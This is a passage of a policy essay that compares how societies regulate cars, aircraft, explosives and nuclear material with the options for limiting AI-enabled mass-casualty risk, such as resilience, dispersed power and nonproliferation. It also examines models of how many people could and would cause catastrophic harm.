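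### How driving became safer

Angry mobs attacked cars in New York City at least 13 times in 1904, according to *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2020). Connecticut had passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901. By 1907 the states had made so many different rules that the car industry asked Congress for a federal licensing law to override them, much as OpenAI now wants a federal law to replace state rules on AI. Stricter requirements took decades. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory in 1927, though New Hampshire still lets most drivers go without it. Congress authorised national safety standards for vehicles in 1966, and New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984.

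Driving became much safer over the same period. About 24 Americans died per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, and about 5.5 in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports a rate of 1.19 for 2024, with 39,254 deaths. In *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), it estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, with 36,640 deaths. It projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would be the sixteenth quarter in a row in which deaths fell.

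Traffic law explains only part of the fall in the death rate. The rate fell by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1921 and 1966, before national vehicle standards existed, and by about 2.7 per cent a year from then until 2025. States already had speed limits and traffic police in the earlier period, but roads, cars and hospitals were also improving.

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that seat belts, airbags and other safety equipment had saved about 27,600 lives in 2012, a year when about 33,800 people died on the roads. Without the equipment, the toll would have been about 61,400, or roughly 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is still well under half the rate for 1966, so equipment explains only part of the fall. It is also unclear how much of that part is due to the law. Manufacturers introduced some equipment before it was required, but many more people wore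 seat belts because of state laws.

Pearl argues that legal scholars overestimate the law's importance when a new technology transforms society, and that costs, convenience and consumers' tastes usually matter more. Her main example is the switch from horses to cars, so her argument explains why people bought cars better than it explains why fewer of them died. Law probably saved many lives on the roads, but nobody has established how much of the decline in deaths it caused.

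### One misuse every 25 years

Traffic law also tolerates a great deal of failure. About 40,000 Americans a year have been dying on the roads even with its rules in force. The police stop some dangerous drivers before they crash, but much of the law applies after a crash, when courts punish the driver and insurers pay the victims.

If a weapon killed a million people each time somebody used it, one use every 25 years would match the road toll of 40,000 deaths a year. If 250 million people had the weapon, roughly the number of American drivers, the share who used it each year would have to stay below 1.6 in ten billion to keep deaths below that toll.

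| Deaths per misuse | Misuses that would match 40,000 deaths a year | Highest tolerable yearly misuse rate among 250 million holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 a year | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 a year | 1.6 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 every 25 years | 1.6 in 10 billion |

No system of tests, fines and insurance could come near the last figure. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom guesses, 250 million holders would include 250 such people. If each of them attacked once in 50 years, there would be five attacks and five million deaths a year. To reduce deaths to the level of road deaths, the authorities would have to stop more than 99 per cent of the attacks.

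Reducing the number of holders is much more promising. If only 10,000 people had the weapon, the tolerable misuse rate would rise 25,000-fold, to four in a million per year. Careful vetting might keep misuse that low. But it would mean refusing nearly everybody, whereas under traffic law almost any adult who can pass a test can get a licence.

Regulators would also find it hard to learn from experience. Road safety agencies have tens of thousands of deaths a year to study, so they can tell fairly quickly whether a new rule works. For the imaginary weapon, 25 years without an attack would prove little. If attacks occurred at random once every 12.5 years on average, twice the tolerable rate, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of seeing none in 25 years. Regulators would need about 75 years without an attack to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was tolerable.

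Matching the average toll is a lenient standard. A country lives with 40,000 separate deaths a year without changing its constitution, but a million deaths in one week could start the cycle of panic and repression that Ackerman described.

### What cars did to the police

Traffic law has restricted Americans' liberty more than the comparison suggests. Seo (2019), in *Policing the Open Road*, argues that cars led Americans to accept, and even expect, pervasive police power. She explains in her essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* that before cars, police forces were small and dealt mainly with people on the margins, such as vagrants and drunks. Only five states had any kind of state police in 1905. By the end of the 1930s, almost every state had a force, set up mainly to enforce traffic laws.

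The new traffic codes were so long that everybody broke them, including respectable citizens who had seldom met a police officer. Officers could not punish everyone, so they had to use discretion. Training manuals encouraged them to be polite and lenient to avoid offending respectable drivers. The courts also gave officers more discretion. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a Prohibition case, the Supreme Court let them search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it carried illegal goods.

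Seo traces the consequences to *Whren v. United States* (1996). A vice squad officer in Washington, D.C., noticed two young black men waiting at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. He suspected drugs but had no specific evidence, so he stopped them for turning without a signal and driving too fast, and then saw crack cocaine in the car. All nine justices held that the stop was lawful whatever the officer's motive. Almost any driver will commit some violation if an officer follows for long enough, so the ruling lets the police stop nearly any driver they choose. According to Seo, statistics show that officers looking for drugs in this way have disproportionately targeted minorities.

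This happened while elections continued. Legislators passed sensible safety rules that gave officials a power over everyone that few voters had asked for. The danger came more from the breadth of the traffic codes than from their strictness. A severe law that covers only 10,000 licensed laboratories gives the police no excuse to stop the 300 million people outside them, but a mild law against possessing common chemicals might give them one.

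Cameras could remove some of the discretion. A speed camera records every car above the limit, whoever is driving, and it cannot search the car. In a 2010 Cochrane review, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 per cent near speed cameras, though many of the studies they reviewed were weak.

In *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney describe the disadvantages of automatic enforcement. A camera identifies the car, so the law presumes the owner guilty unless he names another driver. They fear that AI could extend automatic enforcement to most laws by sending each person individual instructions and using any disobedience as evidence in court. Such a system would need surveillance everywhere, and Penney's research suggests that personal legal warnings make people less willing to speak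 and act freely. Officers enforce a broad law selectively, and machines can enforce it completely only by watching everybody. Legislators can avoid both problems by keeping the law narrow, so that few people need checking.

### Aircraft, explosives and nuclear material

Aviation is a closer comparison than driving, because one failure can kill hundreds of people and regulators try to prevent the first one. They approve each aircraft design before airlines can use it, and they repeatedly check pilots' skill and health. They can also ground aircraft already in service, as American regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei's proposed AI regulator would have a similar power over AI models, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

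Aviation also shows the limits of licensing. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence, who had hidden a mental illness from his employer, deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain and killed the 149 other people on board. Airlines protect themselves against dangerous passengers by searching everyone, which people accept partly because they can leave the airport.

Explosives law intrudes much less on the public. Since 2003, almost anyone who acquires commercial explosives in the United States has needed a federal licence or permit. Applicants go through a background check, inspectors can visit the places where they store explosives, and sellers must keep records of the kind Mill wanted for poisons. Roughly 10,000 businesses and individuals hold a licence or permit, and most other Americans never notice the law.

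The rules for nuclear material are stricter still. Companies that hold material suitable for a bomb must account for it, vet their staff and employ armed guards. Insurance also works differently. In 1957 Congress capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident, because no insurer would cover the worst case.

Elected legislatures made all these rules and can repeal them, so in principle democracy is compatible with regulation far stricter than traffic law. Nearly any adult may drive because a driver seldom kills more than a few people. That doesn't suggest equally mild rules would be enough for a weapon that could kill a million.

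The hardest case would be a technology with as many users as the car and as much destructive power as a nuclear bomb. A general-purpose AI model might come close if it gave its users enough help with biological weapons. Licensing its users like drivers would let too many people have it, but banning it would deprive everybody of its ordinary uses. Legislators would have to restrict the dangerous abilities and leave the rest available, which would work only if developers could reliably separate them. Traffic law doesn't show how to do that, because a car's ability to carry people can't be separated from its ability to kill them.

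## The argument for defence and dispersed power over central control

Licences and bans are meant to keep weapons away from the few people who would use them. Critics of central control doubt that this can work for long. Some want defences that protect people whoever the attacker is. Others want force, or the technology behind it, to remain spread among many people so that no ruler can abuse it. Many writers hold both views, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a person can want air filters and vaccines without wanting every household to own a powerful AI model.

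### Glass cannons

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the term "glass cannon" for technologies that are cheap and fragile but can do damage far out of proportion to their cost. Its example is a student with some AI chips and a $200 DNA order. The essay warns that governments will be tempted to build a "Zero-Tolerance State", which predicts crimes, regulates speech and licenses knowledge in pursuit of safety it cannot deliver. The essay instead favours early warning systems, spare capacity in critical infrastructure, and citizens who can judge risks for themselves.

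The essay's case against surveillance is thin. It points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent terrorist attacks "from Boston to Paris", but a list of failures doesn't show how many attacks surveillance prevented. The case for adaptability is better. Democracies change course often and spread the work of invention over millions of people, so they should cope well with a threat nobody predicted. AEI cites the Covid-19 vaccines, though democracies' record in that pandemic was mixed. But a society adapts by suffering a harm and learning from it. That works for attacks that kill dozens and could work for thousands, but it is a poor plan if the first attack kills a tenth of the population. AEI accepts that free societies cannot harden themselves against every conceivable attack.

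### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more detailed programme, which he calls d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes building technologies that make protection easier relative to attack, provided they do not give more power to a central authority.

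Buterin argues that liberal and democratic institutions do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, people fight one another until somebody strong enough to protect them takes lasting control. When protection is easy, people have no reason to accept Hobbes's bargain of submitting to a ruler in return for safety. But the protection must also be widely held. A medieval castle was an excellent defence, but it kept the peasants under the lord who owned it. Buterin prefers the examples of Switzerland and of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples long lived beyond the reach of the states in the valleys. By this reasoning, Bostrom's Panopticon is like the castle, because it defends everyone by putting them in somebody's power.

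Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when filters already clean the air in most buildings. Pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day of its identification, and laboratories anywhere can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears in two months.

Partial cooperation might be enough to shrink an outbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that each infected person would normally infect four others, and that air filters cut this to two. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and each of them infects 90 per cent fewer people, the average falls to 2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 0.92. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would then shrink with each round of infections, to about 430 new cases in the tenth. Without the filters the average would be 1.84, and the tenth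 round would bring about 445,000 new cases. The filters and advice together shrink the outbreak without anyone having to identify the attacker or watch the 40 per cent who ignore the advice.

By the same arithmetic, a virus as contagious as measles, which infects roughly 15 people per case where nobody is immune, would still infect about 3.5 per case despite these defences. An attacker who could choose the pathogen would have a reason to choose one that contagious, or one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. The filters and testers would also have to be in place before an attack, and most buildings do not have them.

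Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received was that AI far more capable than people could arrive within about five years, which may be too soon to build all these defences unless somebody also slows the danger down. He concedes the point and suggests two remedies. One is legal liability, which would fall mainly on the users of AI, but also on developers and the companies that offer AI services. He would extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to secure its machines. Liability has the weakness raised earlier in Nozick's discussion of compensation, which is that nobody could pay for a million deaths.

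The other remedy is a "soft pause", for use only if liability seemed too weak. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, while consumers' computers would be exempt. By withholding the signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would cover every industrial chip or none, so the bodies could not use them to favour or punish anyone in particular. Buterin's programme began as an alternative to central control, but this remedy would give three institutions a switch over most of the world's AI. He thinks the switch is worth having for an emergency, so his reasoning does not rule out central control that is narrow and cannot single anyone out.

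### How long restrictions on AI can last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument for resilience to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without needing to be treated as a separate species. They expect AI's economic effects to be gradual because organisations change slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

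The case for resilience does not depend on who is right in that dispute. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can skip the slow process companies go through to adopt new tools. They oppose restriction because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons have one in scarce enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and freely available models trail the best ones by a few months. Each new model would require new restrictions, and the government's powers over research would keep growing. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the restrictions would fail all at once, and society would have built no other defences.

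They think a restriction deserves more suspicion if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, or bypasses the normal process of making law. This test resembles the earlier checklist for access controls, but it is stricter on laws that act before harm occurs, such as the smallpox law.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical evidence comes from computer security. Teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing repairs, and governments did not restrict who could use a computer. Automatic tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have gained most because they have fuller access to their own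 systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI could upset this balance again, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended.

Computer security is a hopeful but imperfect precedent for biology. A company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before health workers can give it to a billion people. The worst computer worms also destroyed money and data, which people can replace, unlike the lives lost in a pandemic.

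In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains more precisely why restrictions on AI weaken over time. She distinguishes the cost of building the world's best model, which keeps rising, from the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, which falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Work that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good laptop a couple of years later, and a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

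Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns that the spread of AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. It proposes tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building safeguards into the models. Toner shares this fear, but she thinks these measures can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. She calls the delay an adaptation buffer. Once the best models can do something dangerous, everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do, and there is limited time to stockpile masks, monitor for new diseases and repair weak computer systems.

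This strategy works only if a country can build its defences before freely available models catch up. If the models catch up in six months and the country needs 18 months to build its stockpile, it will be exposed for a year. A restriction that delayed those models by another year would close the gap, so Toner supports limited restrictions. She also says that if AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once, she doesn't much like humanity's chances. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restriction is futile because freely available models are only a few months behind. But so short a lag is also a problem for resilience, because few public works can be finished in that time.

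Both sides support some access controls. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, and Toner lists similar measures. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that favours spreading AI widely, would require DNA companies to check who their customers are and would ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The two sides disagree mainly over restricting AI models themselves and how much time doing so would gain.

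### Why governments neglect resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they want resilience to become central.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame politics for the neglect of resilience. A president can order a few companies to hold back a model, and the companies bear the cost. Resilience needs money from the legislature, cooperation between agencies, and work by thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments. They admit that the American federal government is not known for being good at this. The explanation is convincing, but it weakens their proposal, because a defence that depends on a competent government offers less protection under the governments people actually have.

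Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. If a leading AI company's foundation became the main funder of public protection, society might be safer, but power would hardly be more dispersed.

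### Whether attack is getting easier

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to do harm with a technology and how hard it is to protect against it. Most of the writers so far assume that new technology is shifting this balance towards attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that there is little historical evidence for this. He cites a chart of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013, which swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

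Tabarrok finds the same stability in computing and genomics. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks. He suggests that attackers are usually defenders as well. An invader has to defend the land he takes, and a hacker has secrets of his own to protect, so a new technology tends to strengthen and endanger the same people.

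*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply concerned mainly with AI systems that might attack humanity, disputes what the chart measures. Scholars usually apply the concept to a pair of states fighting over a particular territory, so a worldwide death rate cannot measure it. Easy defence can even raise the death rate by prolonging a war, as it did in the First World War. Even if the balance is stable on average, somebody could destroy a society during a temporary swing. The worst wars have also become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each later century did. One reader answered that wars may simply have become more synchronised. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but barely changed the worldwide death rate, whereas the world wars involved most of the great powers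 at once.

For lone attackers, the chart matters less than Tabarrok's explanation of it. States hesitate to use weapons that others could turn on them, because they have territory and people to protect. An attacker who expects to die has nothing to defend, so he lacks the restraint that Tabarrok thinks keeps the balance stable. The genome figures are more relevant, but reading DNA is different from making a virus, and the lowest prices are recent. Stable losses can also hide a change in the balance, because people keep valuables off computer networks they cannot protect. They cannot avoid an airborne virus in the same way, because they have to breathe.

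### One attacker against everybody

A contagious pathogen also copies itself, as Joy warned, so it can spread without further effort from the attacker. But somebody has to make a vaccine, deliver it and persuade people to take it, and even at $1 a dose, vaccinating the whole world would cost $8 billion. Discovering a protective technology at the same time as a harmful one is therefore not enough, because the protective one has to be in use nearly everywhere, while the harmful one may need to be used only once.

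Critics of resilience are only partly right that a defender must cover every threat while an attacker needs one gap. Some protections work against whole classes of threat. An air filter, for example, can remove a virus that nobody has identified. An attacker also has to complete a long series of steps. If a biological attack takes ten steps and a novice has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all ten is about 11 per cent. Defenders can lower that chance by making any of the steps harder, for instance by screening DNA orders.

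Uplift works in the other direction. If an AI model raised the novice's chance of success at each step to 95 per cent, the chance of finishing would be about 60 per cent, so a modest improvement at every step would have turned a probable failure into a probable success. Broad defences would still reduce the number of deaths after an attack. They would also help against natural diseases and accidents, so they would be worth building even if no terrorist ever learned to make a virus. But they cannot guarantee that the first attack will be small.

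### Weapons and the vote

The argument for dispersing force is based on the danger posed by rulers and barely addresses the danger posed by murderers. George Orwell gave its best-known version in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published two months after Hiroshima. He proposed that ages in which the main weapon is expensive tend towards despotism, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical weapons", and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible, and the smuggled rifle with letting Boers and Tibetans fight for their independence. He expected the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries could make, to leave a few great empires that nobody inside or outside could overthrow.

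The American historian Carroll Quigley developed a similar theory in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966) and in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, published after his death. He contrasted amateur weapons, which people can afford and learn to use quickly, with specialist weapons, which need money and long training. Quigley thought that amateur weapons, where they are the best available, favour democracy because a government cannot easily force its will on a majority, while specialist weapons favour rule by the minority who control them.

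*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on LessWrong, extends the theory to drones. It suggests that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy, that gunpowder shifted power towards large numbers of men, and that drones may end the advantage of numbers. A state that can manufacture its soldiers may no longer need popular support. It could ignore mass protests, but individual hackers and saboteurs could still harm it. One reader objected that longbows, pikes and guns had broken the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before mass democracy. Another argued that robots can destroy an army but cannot make a hostile population accept a government, so rulers will still need consent unless they are willing to kill or expel everybody.

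The theory combines two claims, that rulers fear armed citizens and that rulers need citizens to fight for them, which research supports to different degrees. *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel's review of the literature, finds little correlation around the world between heavily armed citizens and democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they needed the help of NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the first claim reply that citizens don't need to be able to win, since a ruler may be deterred if crushing them would bring heavy losses. Libya hardly tests that reply, because Gaddafi was not deterred.

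The claim about armies has more support. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came during or around major wars, and von Knebel cites a 2018 statistical study by Ingesson and colleagues in support of the link. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni proposed a mathematical model in 2008 to explain it. In their model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from victory. Rulers can promise them money but may break the promise after the war. Giving conscripts the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then vote for the payments themselves.

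Mass armies depended on railways as well as guns. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew enormously when railways could carry and feed them, and that the French Revolution made surprisingly little difference. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. If conscription helped people win the vote, democracy has already survived the decline of the conditions that helped create it.

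Timing is weak evidence of cause, since wars also bring down governments and bring women into factories. Mass armies are not sufficient for democracy. The Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of men without giving them free elections. They are not necessary either, because New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. The connection also has a less attractive side, as Switzerland had a citizen army of men and let women vote in national elections only in 1971.

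Under conscription, the state's need for citizens' cooperation protected them more than their ability to kill its officials did, though Orwell's readers might conclude otherwise. AI that replaced soldiers and workers would weaken that protection, which is also how Forethought thinks a small group could seize power. Spreading weapons among the public would not restore the state's need for people's cooperation.

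### A rifle and a plague

The theory carries over to mass-casualty weapons only if they share the feature that made the rifle democratic, which is that a cause needs many supporters before it becomes dangerous to the state. One person with a rifle can murder several people but cannot overthrow a government. A million people with rifles might, but somebody would first have to persuade them to act together.

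One person could release a contagious pathogen against the wishes of everybody else, and the others could not stop him by having pathogens of their own. Pathogens do not help people resist a tyrant either, because they cannot aim a plague at him, and a ruler with sealed rooms and the first doses of vaccine might be the safest person in the country. The threat of a plague also could not hold a government to account as an election does. If thousands of strangers could each make the threat, their demands would conflict, and satisfying one person would provoke another.

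Drones can favour either democracy or tyranny, depending on how many people are needed to operate them. If each drone needs a pilot, an army of drones needs an army of willing people, much as an army of riflemen does. If one person can direct ten million drones, as in Russell's scenario, force depends on money and software instead of the number of people willing to fight. Automation could therefore turn drones from a democratic weapon into a tyrannical one even if their price stayed the same.

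Orwell saw the difficulty, and recalled a wartime rumour that a "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilisation as easily as lighting a firework. He wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or "plunged us back into barbarism", but did not say which was likelier. He based his rule about cheap weapons on muskets and rifles, so it gives no reason to expect a good result from a cheap weapon that can kill a city's population.

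### Who controls the AI models

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the technologist Jeremy Howard argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, concentrate power and perhaps undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. He distinguishes rules on how people use AI from rules on who may develop it. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten civilisation, he reasons, rules on development would leave that power with a few companies and officials, and everyone else would have no way to counter it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Howard, Narayanan and the philosopher Seth Lazar argue that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it.

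The argument is strong for most of what AI does. Like the rifle, a model that helps people read a budget, organise a campaign or argue with a tax office has more political effect when more people use it. *The Intelligence Curse* adds an economic argument that states and companies invest in people partly because they need their work. Spreading AI tools that make workers more productive should therefore preserve some of the bargaining power that conscription once gave soldiers.

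The argument for dispersed power is much weaker for help with biological weapons, which gives citizens nothing they could use against an oppressive government. A narrow restriction on that help would take little power from the public, provided that its enforcers could not extend it to other subjects. Howard fears that they would, which is a reasonable concern about broad licensing and a good argument for the checklist of appeals, reviews and narrow targets.

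Free access to models may also disperse less power than Howard hopes. A person with a rifle had roughly the same weapon as a soldier. But a person who downloads a model can run one copy on a home computer, while a company or government with the same model can run a million copies in its data centres. Access protects people from depending on a single supplier, but it does not give them as much power as those who own the data centres.

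### Thiel's warning

The investor Peter Thiel treats the fear of catastrophe as the danger. According to Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he told The New York Times that "one-world governance" is people's default answer to every existential risk, and that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon constantly. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes him calling such a world state "another type of a bad singularity".

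*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Thiel's idea of the Antichrist from private lectures in 2025 to an essay Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things. His model is a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who promises peace and wins the world's affection before he rules it. Thiel sees climate activists and AI safety researchers as unwittingly helping such a figure by creating the treaties and regulators that a tyrant would later need.

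Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's warning about seeking safety in world government. Thiel usefully adds that the public may welcome the tyrant and that his early supporters may be sincere.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and was an early investor in many AI companies. These interests do not make his argument false, but they may explain why it leaves out that a tyrant would need surveillance software at least as much as treaties. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is well designed. Thiel's warning is a reason to oppose a world authority that voters could not remove, but not a national law that makes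 DNA companies check their orders.

It also leaves out the repression that, as Ackerman warned, tends to follow an attack. *The Intelligence Curse* raises the same concern and concludes that those who care most about liberty should advocate most strongly for preventing a catastrophe. An attack that killed a million people would help a would-be tyrant more than any help he may get from warnings about one.

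## How many people could and would cause mass-casualty harm

All four positions depend on how many people could cause mass-casualty harm and how many of those would, and nobody has measured either number well. If thousands of people were able and willing to kill millions, a free country might have to consider something like Bostrom's Panopticon, but building it would be absurd if there were no such people.

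### A formula for survival

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, combined the two numbers in a formula. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He suspected that intelligent species learn to engineer living things, because it is so useful in medicine, and that someone then uses the skill to destroy their civilization. His model therefore concerns the end of technical civilization, a far greater harm than the death of a million people.

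Suppose *E* people can end civilization, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in a given year. Each person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*, so if they act independently, the chance that they all refrain for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He calls this figure a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name, and he acknowledges that far fewer people were actually engineering organisms. The figure is a rough guide to how many people could exploit a civilization-ending technique if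 somebody discovered one. He had no similar way to measure P.

| People able to end civilization (E) | Yearly chance that each does (P) | Median survival | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 17% |
| 18,000 | 1 in 10 million | 390 years | 84% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 84% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 years | 98% |

Only the product of E and P matters, so cutting either tenfold gains the same amount of time. But cutting E by barring nine in ten geneticists from their work would delay many cures, whereas cutting P tenfold might take better vetting, closer supervision and help for colleagues in distress. Better defences would also lower E, because Sotos counts only people whose attacks would get past them.

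The medians make the risk look lower than it is. If E grew by 2 per cent a year, the median of 39 years would fall to 29, and the median of 3,900 years to about 220. A long median also leaves some near-term risk. With 10,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, but the chance of disaster within the first ten years is still 1 per cent.

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This figure cannot be used as P because it is a share of people, and P is a yearly rate. Treating it as a yearly rate would give civilization a median survival time of less than four years with Sotos's 180,000 scientists. If one in a million of those scientists belonged to the residual, and each of them attacked about once in 50 years, P would be one in 50 million and the median would be about 190 years.

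Reducing the number of willing attackers also looks more worthwhile under the formula than it did in Bostrom's arithmetic. If willing attackers are so rare that most years pass without one, halving their number doubles the median survival time.

In Joshua Cooper's 2013 model, as Sotos describes it, the population is ten billion and grows by 2 per cent a year. Everyone is able to release an agent that kills about half of humanity, and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year. Cooper found that such a species would last 8,000 years on average. With the same numbers, Sotos's formula gives a median lifetime of six hours.

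The two results differ so much because Sotos stops at the first attack, while Cooper continues until fewer than 4,000 people are left. Ten billion people would release about 1,000 of these agents in the first year, so their civilization would collapse almost immediately. The survivors might then number a few hundred thousand. With so few people, an attack would occur only every few decades, and population growth could replace the losses until a run of bad luck wiped them out. Most of Cooper's 8,000 years would therefore come after the collapse.

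### Where the formula could mislead

Sotos assumes that the weapon never fails, but real attackers often do. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the median survival time would be 100 times longer than if every attempt did. The authorities would also learn from failed attempts, although other attackers might too. But the formula ignores attacks that kill thousands without ending civilization, and several of those could ruin a democracy.

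Attackers may not act independently, since some imitate others, and this could cause attacks to cluster in time. For a given average number of attacks, clustering leaves more years with none, so a society that a single attack would destroy would last longer on average. If a society could survive one engineered epidemic but not three at once, clustering would make things worse.

P can also change with politics. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, a police state that stopped half of all capable attackers but made the rest twice as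 willing would have gained nothing. However, his central example is fictional, and both Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo came from democracies.

Nobody knows P, and putting an average guess into the formula exaggerates the danger. Suppose everybody has the same P, which is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance of surviving 100 years is 17 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, so the expected chance is about 57 per cent. But the average of the two rates is about one in 20 million, which gives a chance of only 40 per cent. The high rate dominates the average, even though there is an even chance that the true rate is 100 times lower.

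Sotos writes that any spread of P around its average makes survival less likely. This is true when P differs between people, because if one capable person is certain to attack, it doesn't matter how peaceful the others are, but it is wrong when everyone has the same P and the spread reflects only our uncertainty about its value.

The expected chance of survival is only 57 per cent, but experience can reduce uncertainty about the attack rate. If 180,000 people were able to attack throughout a century and none did, the probability of the lower rate would rise from 50 to about 86 per cent. We can learn much less from the past, because few people, if any, have had that ability.

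### Attackers so far

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

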